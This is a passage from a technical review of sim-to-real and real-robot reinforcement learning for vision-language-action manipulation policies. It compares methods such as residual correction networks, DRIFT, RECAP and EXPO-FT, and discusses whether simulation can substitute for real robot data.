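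Both policies faced the same sim-to-real gap, so the difference between their results fairly measures how much simulated practice helped on real hardware. The gains on the bowls and the bell are far too large to be chance. On the cup, successes rose from one to five, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 20% of the time if practice had made no difference.

The average does not show how much performance the robot lost outside the simulator. In RoboTwin 2.0, practice had raised success at placing an empty cup from 77.3% to 94.2%. If the real task was the same one, the policy failed nine times out of ten on the real robot. Success at stacking two bowls fell much less, from 75.8% in simulation to 70% in reality. The researchers suggest that the bottle demands precision because it falls if the arm is not aligned at the first attempt, and the same may be true of the cup.

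### Anchoring practice with real demonstrations

Shi and colleagues also practise in simulation, but keep real demonstrations in the training throughout. They first fine-tune the VLA on a mixture of 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task and 1,000 simulated ones, which a program generates by adapting replays of the real recordings. The policy then practises in ManiSkill, and each update minimises a combined loss:

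$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{RL}} + \beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{real}})$$

The first term is computed from simulated attempts and their rewards. The second is the ordinary cloning loss on the real demonstrations, weighted by $\beta$, which ranged from 0.01 to 1 depending on the model and task. This second term penalizes updates that improve the policy in simulation but make it worse at predicting people's actions from real camera images. The method doesn't require rewards for the real recordings or a simulator that looks real.

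The table shows results for π0.5 on a real Franka arm.

| Success (%) | Trials | Real demonstrations only | Real and simulated demonstrations | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 64 | 71.9 | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Push the named cube | 60 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 18.3 |
| Open a drawer | 20 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 65.0 |
| Close a drawer | 20 | 35.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| Average | | 26.7 | 45.9 | 66.1 |

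OpenVLA improved by a similar amount, from 40.0% with both kinds of demonstration to 64.0% with reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from a single trained policy. For π0.5, most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from the drawer trials, where successes rose from 2 to 13 out of 20. The gain on pick and place, 8 more successes in 64 trials, could be due to chance.

The method needs both real and simulated demonstrations. Without real demonstrations in either stage, π0.5 succeeded in only 6.3% of real pick-and-place attempts. Removing them from only the practice stage also lowered success substantially, which suggests that a policy adapts too closely to the simulator when it no longer trains on real demonstrations. Without simulated demonstrations in the first stage, the policy earned so few rewards that it had learned almost nothing after three million simulated steps.

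Shi and colleagues then tested pick and place with new kinds of object, or with the gripper starting 5 centimetres from its usual position and turned by 30 degrees. The policy trained only on real demonstrations got much worse under both changes. Adding simulated demonstrations helped, and the policy trained with reinforcement learning lost the least. The three policies had performed fairly similarly under familiar conditions, so better reliability alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

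One of their control experiments complicates the earlier finding that good recordings can replace much of reinforcement learning. They trained π0.5 by cloning on the 20 real drawer demonstrations plus 160,000 simulated steps recorded from a policy that had learned by reinforcement learning. The cloned policy opened the real drawer in 20% of trials, against 65% for the policy that practised for itself. On pick and place, the success rates were 75.0% and 81.3%. The drawer result shows that cloning a successful policy's attempts does not always match reinforcement learning. The cause may still be the data, because recordings from an already capable policy contain few of the awkward situations that a learner gets into.

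### Hiding the simulated images

Kim and colleagues, at KAIST and Microsoft Research, address the difference in appearance between simulation and reality by keeping images away from the part that learns in simulation. The VLA, GR00T N1.5, stays frozen and uses the camera as usual. A small residual network corrects the VLA's actions and receives only the position and orientation of the relevant objects, the state of the arm and the VLA's proposed action. The simulator provides exact object positions, while on the real robot tracking software estimates them from the camera.

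The method has four steps:

1. People record 30 demonstrations per task on the real arm.
2. A program replays the same movements in simulation, which gives a second set of recordings. One copy of the VLA trains on the real images and another on the simulated ones, so that the two propose similar actions.
3. The small network practises in simulation on top of the simulated copy, with dense rewards. Training adds errors to the object positions and sometimes removes them altogether.
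4. On the real robot, the network corrects the real copy without further training. If the tracker loses an object, the program blanks out its position, a situation the network has practised.

Across five tasks with 20 trials each, the robot's successes rose from 42 to 76 out of 100. They rose from 7 to 17 out of 20 for lifting a cube, from 9 to 16 for placing it in a bowl, from 7 to 15 for stacking cubes and from 14 to 20 for closing a drawer. Standing a fallen cup upright improved least, from 5 to 8.

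| What corrects the VLA | Successes in 100 real trials |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 |
| A network trained on simulated images | 47 |
| An image-based copy of a network that used exact simulator data | 46 |
| Object positions, without added errors or gaps | 52 |
| Object positions, with both | 76 |

A network trained on simulated images barely helped on the real robot, so appearance is the larger obstacle for these tasks, as Kim and colleagues conclude. But accurate object positions were not enough either. Most of the gain appeared only when the network had also been trained with tracking errors and dropouts. Success on the cup task rose by 47 points in simulation but only 15 on the real robot, and contact physics may explain the difference. The method also requires someone to specify which objects matter in each task.

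Saito and colleagues, from the same group, avoid the tracker by giving their correction network the VLA's internal summary of the images. In real-world tests with 40 trials per condition, corrections learned in simulation improved both of their VLAs, Flower and GR00T N1.7, on all four tasks. With Flower, successful button presses rose from 27 to 40 and successful block pushes from 9 to 20. With GR00T N1.7, successful cup stacks rose from 7 to 18. Flower gained only a little at cup stacking, where it had already done much better in reality than in simulation.

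Kim and colleagues leave out contact forces because simulators model them poorly, but Saito and colleagues give their network the force on the wrist, and the network still works on the real arm. Neither of Saito and colleagues' two ablations removes this input, so it is unclear whether the network benefits from it or has learned to ignore it.

### Learning from simulated images without demonstrations

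Marangola and colleagues showed that policies trained on simulated images can work on a real arm. Their method, DRIFT, uses a vision network pretrained on real photographs to turn each image into features. This network stays frozen so that it doesn't specialise in simulated images. A second, small network learns with PPO to control the arm from these features. Each policy learns a single task, and the method uses neither a VLA nor demonstrations.

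They compared this with the usual two-stage method, in which a teacher policy first learns by reinforcement learning with exact object positions. A student policy then learns from images through DAgger, with the teacher as the expert. Both methods used the same network design and computing budget.

| Success (%) | Real trials | Direct, simulation | Direct, real | Teacher and student, simulation | Teacher and student, real |
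|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 20 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| Push a T-shaped block onto a target | 30 | 99.3 | 76.7 | 93.6 | 30.0 |
| Insert a peg | 30 | 82.3 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 23.3 |

The two methods performed similarly in simulation, but direct reinforcement learning did much better on the real robot. The policies had practised lifting only a black cube. On four unfamiliar objects, with 20 trials each, direct reinforcement learning succeeded in 88.8% of attempts and the student in 50.0%. The researchers trained each method three times and reported only the version that did best on the real robot, so both figures overstate typical performance.

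This is close to the DAgger control that the plate experiment lacked. The student trained in states it reached itself, as the reinforcement learning policy did, yet it performed much worse when conditions changed. So the training objective seems to matter as well as the data, at least here. The comparison is imperfect because the teacher acts on exact positions that the student can't determine from an image, so the student may be unable to reproduce some of the teacher's actions.

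The researchers also swapped the frozen vision network while keeping everything else the same. On the peg task, two larger networks reached about 73% in simulation but only 3.3% and 10.0% on the real arm, while the one they chose reached 82.2% and 66.7%. A simulated score can therefore be a very poor guide when comparing designs. It seems more useful within a single training run. Shi and colleagues tested their π0.5 policies on the real arm at several points during practice, and success there generally rose with success in simulation.

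### Practising on the real robot

Practising on real hardware avoids the gap between simulation and reality. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence did this for folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso. Cloth, bending cardboard and liquids are hard to simulate, and the rigid-body simulator that Shi and colleagues used cannot represent them.

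Their method is called RECAP. One round works as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator may take over to correct a mistake.
2. A value network learns to predict, from the images and the instruction, how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as very long.
3. The value network rates each recorded action by whether it brought success closer than expected. Suppose it predicts 400 remaining steps before an action sequence and 300 after 50 steps. The robot has then gained 50 steps on the prediction, so the advantage is positive.
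4. The VLA trains on all the recordings by imitation, but with an extra piece of text in its input that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. Human corrections always count as positive.

When the robot is running, the input always contains the positive label, so the model produces the kind of action that went better than average. This lets a flow model learn from bad attempts as well as good ones, without computing the probability of its actions. Each step reduces the total reward, so the method also rewards speed, which a reward of 1 for any success does not.

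Data from the robots' own practice more than doubled the number of successful espressos and varied laundry items per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success exceeded 90% on everything except the varied laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts, spread over four robots, raised the number folded per hour by about 50% without human corrections. In another test, a folded shirt counted as a success only if its collar faced up, and each attempt started from an arrangement that often led the robot to fold the shirt face down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

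PPO did much worse when trained on the same recordings. Many of them came from older policies, and PPO works best with fresh ones, so this result is consistent with its good results in simulators. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends on people for labels, corrections and resetting the scene. They also describe its exploration as largely greedy, since it finds new solutions only through randomness in the policy and human help.

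The system in *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) needed far less practice. It starts from π0.5, fine-tuned on demonstrations if necessary to reach a success rate of about 40% or more. The VLA proposes several action chunks, a small network suggests a limited change to each, and a critic picks the best of the original and edited chunks. A person can take over at any time, and the system adds their corrections to the training data. The VLA also continues to train.

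On eight real tasks, including flipping a toy egg with a spatula and potting a pool ball, the robot succeeded in all 30 test trials of each task. It had practised for 19.1 minutes on average, or between 8,000 and 20,000 steps, whereas PPO took about two million simulated steps on the plate task. The eight perfect scores are strong evidence of high reliability, but they do not prove that the robot never fails, since a policy with a true success rate of 90% would pass all 30 trials of a task about 4% of the time.

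Human corrections alone do not explain the result. When π0.5 copied them without a reward, its average rose only from 20.5 to 22.1 successes out of 30, and at pool it fell from 23 to 14. The short practice time does not include the initial demonstrations, and on some tasks people had to reset the scene between attempts. Success was fairly easy to check. For scooping sweets, for example, a program counted coloured pixels to see whether the sweets had moved, and such rules were right more than 95% of the time.

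### The dispute over substitutes for real data

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence and one of the developers of its π models, argues in the 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* that substitutes for real robot data limit what a model can learn. These substitutes include simulation, videos of people and recordings made with hand-held grippers. Levine compares them to sporks, which are poor spoons and poor forks, because they are meant to provide the benefits of large-scale data without the cost of collecting it from real robots.

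Levine argues that a substitute for real experience, such as simulation, teaches a robot only behaviour that the real robot can perform and the substitute can represent, and only where the model cannot tell the two settings apart. A model that can distinguish simulated images from real ones may learn a separate way of acting for each. More capable models are better at detecting such differences, so the range of behaviour that meets all three conditions shrinks as models improve. Engineers can hide the differences by removing information from the input, but this also removes the subtle cues that made a large network worth using. Levine still sees substitutes as a useful supplement once a model has plenty of real experience.

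Several experiments fit this argument. Kim and colleagues got their correction network to work on a real arm by not giving it images, which meant they had to list the relevant objects by hand. The larger vision networks that Marangola and colleagues tried lost almost all their performance outside the simulator, although they also differed in training and design. Shi and colleagues' method, which collapses without real demonstrations, uses simulation much as Levine recommends.

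DRIFT is harder to reconcile with it, because DRIFT's policies never trained on data from a real robot. The simulation-trained reasoning model, a large general network that succeeded in 18 of 30 real trials, is also harder to reconcile with it. Both started from networks that had learned from real images, so their results suggest that such images can sometimes make up for a lack of real data about how a robot moves.

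Those who favour simulators, Vedder among them, reply mainly that simulation is cheaper, safer and easier to scale. For the drawer task, Shi and colleagues took about two days to record 200 real demonstrations, but only about one working day to build a simulator that served all four tasks. Generating data and practising then took about 11 hours of unattended computing. The resulting policy used only 20 real demonstrations and did better than one trained on all 200. A robot's early attempts in reinforcement learning are often clumsy, but a simulated arm can't damage itself or hurt anyone. Marangola and colleagues ran 1,024 simulated scenes at once, while the T-shirt experiment used four robots.

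EXPO-FT weakens the argument that practice on real robots takes too long, at least when a robot learns one task at a time. At 19 minutes each, a thousand tasks would take about 320 hours of robot practice, which is a lot to supervise but not unreasonable. The safety argument also depends on the starting policy, because one that already succeeds in half its attempts, with a person ready to intervene, is less dangerous than one that moves at random. Simulation still has a clear advantage for tasks that involve rigid objects and need many attempts. For laundry and coffee, nobody in these experiments had a simulator good enough to compete with real practice, and a learned world model would introduce its own errors.

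### Which gains have appeared on hardware

There is good evidence that gains in reliability carry over to real robots, including for policies that practised only in simulation. Kim and colleagues' correction network is the clearest case, because the VLA underneath it did not change.

Real robots have also recovered from unfamiliar states, but the evidence is weaker. Shi and colleagues tested this for a VLA, with one policy per method and a single task. DRIFT's result with unfamiliar objects comes from 80 trials per method, but its policies are not VLAs. No real-robot experiment covered here repeats the test in which the object moves during the attempt, where reinforcement learning had one of its largest advantages in simulation.

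Nobody has shown a real robot using a new method for a known task. Li and colleagues did not include the can and the pot in their real tests, so we don't know whether the pushing their policy learned in simulation would work with real friction. In the other experiments, researchers counted successes but did not compare the robots' movements with the demonstrations. RECAP made robots faster, but the gain could come equally from new movements or from dropping pauses and failed grasps.

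Whether hardware tests have included tasks that were not demonstrated depends on the kind of policy. DRIFT's arm inserted a peg without demonstrations of how to do it, but its policy can do only that task and takes no instructions. The reasoning model follows instructions and also learned without demonstrations in that project, though it had already practised the tasks of its 30 trials in simulation. For VLAs trained first by imitation, every real-robot test described here used tasks that people or programs had demonstrated. The closest to an exception is the cube task of Shi and colleagues, in which orange and green cubes appeared in simulation but not in the real demonstrations. However, the overall success rate of 18.3% combines these cubes with the colours that people had demonstrated.
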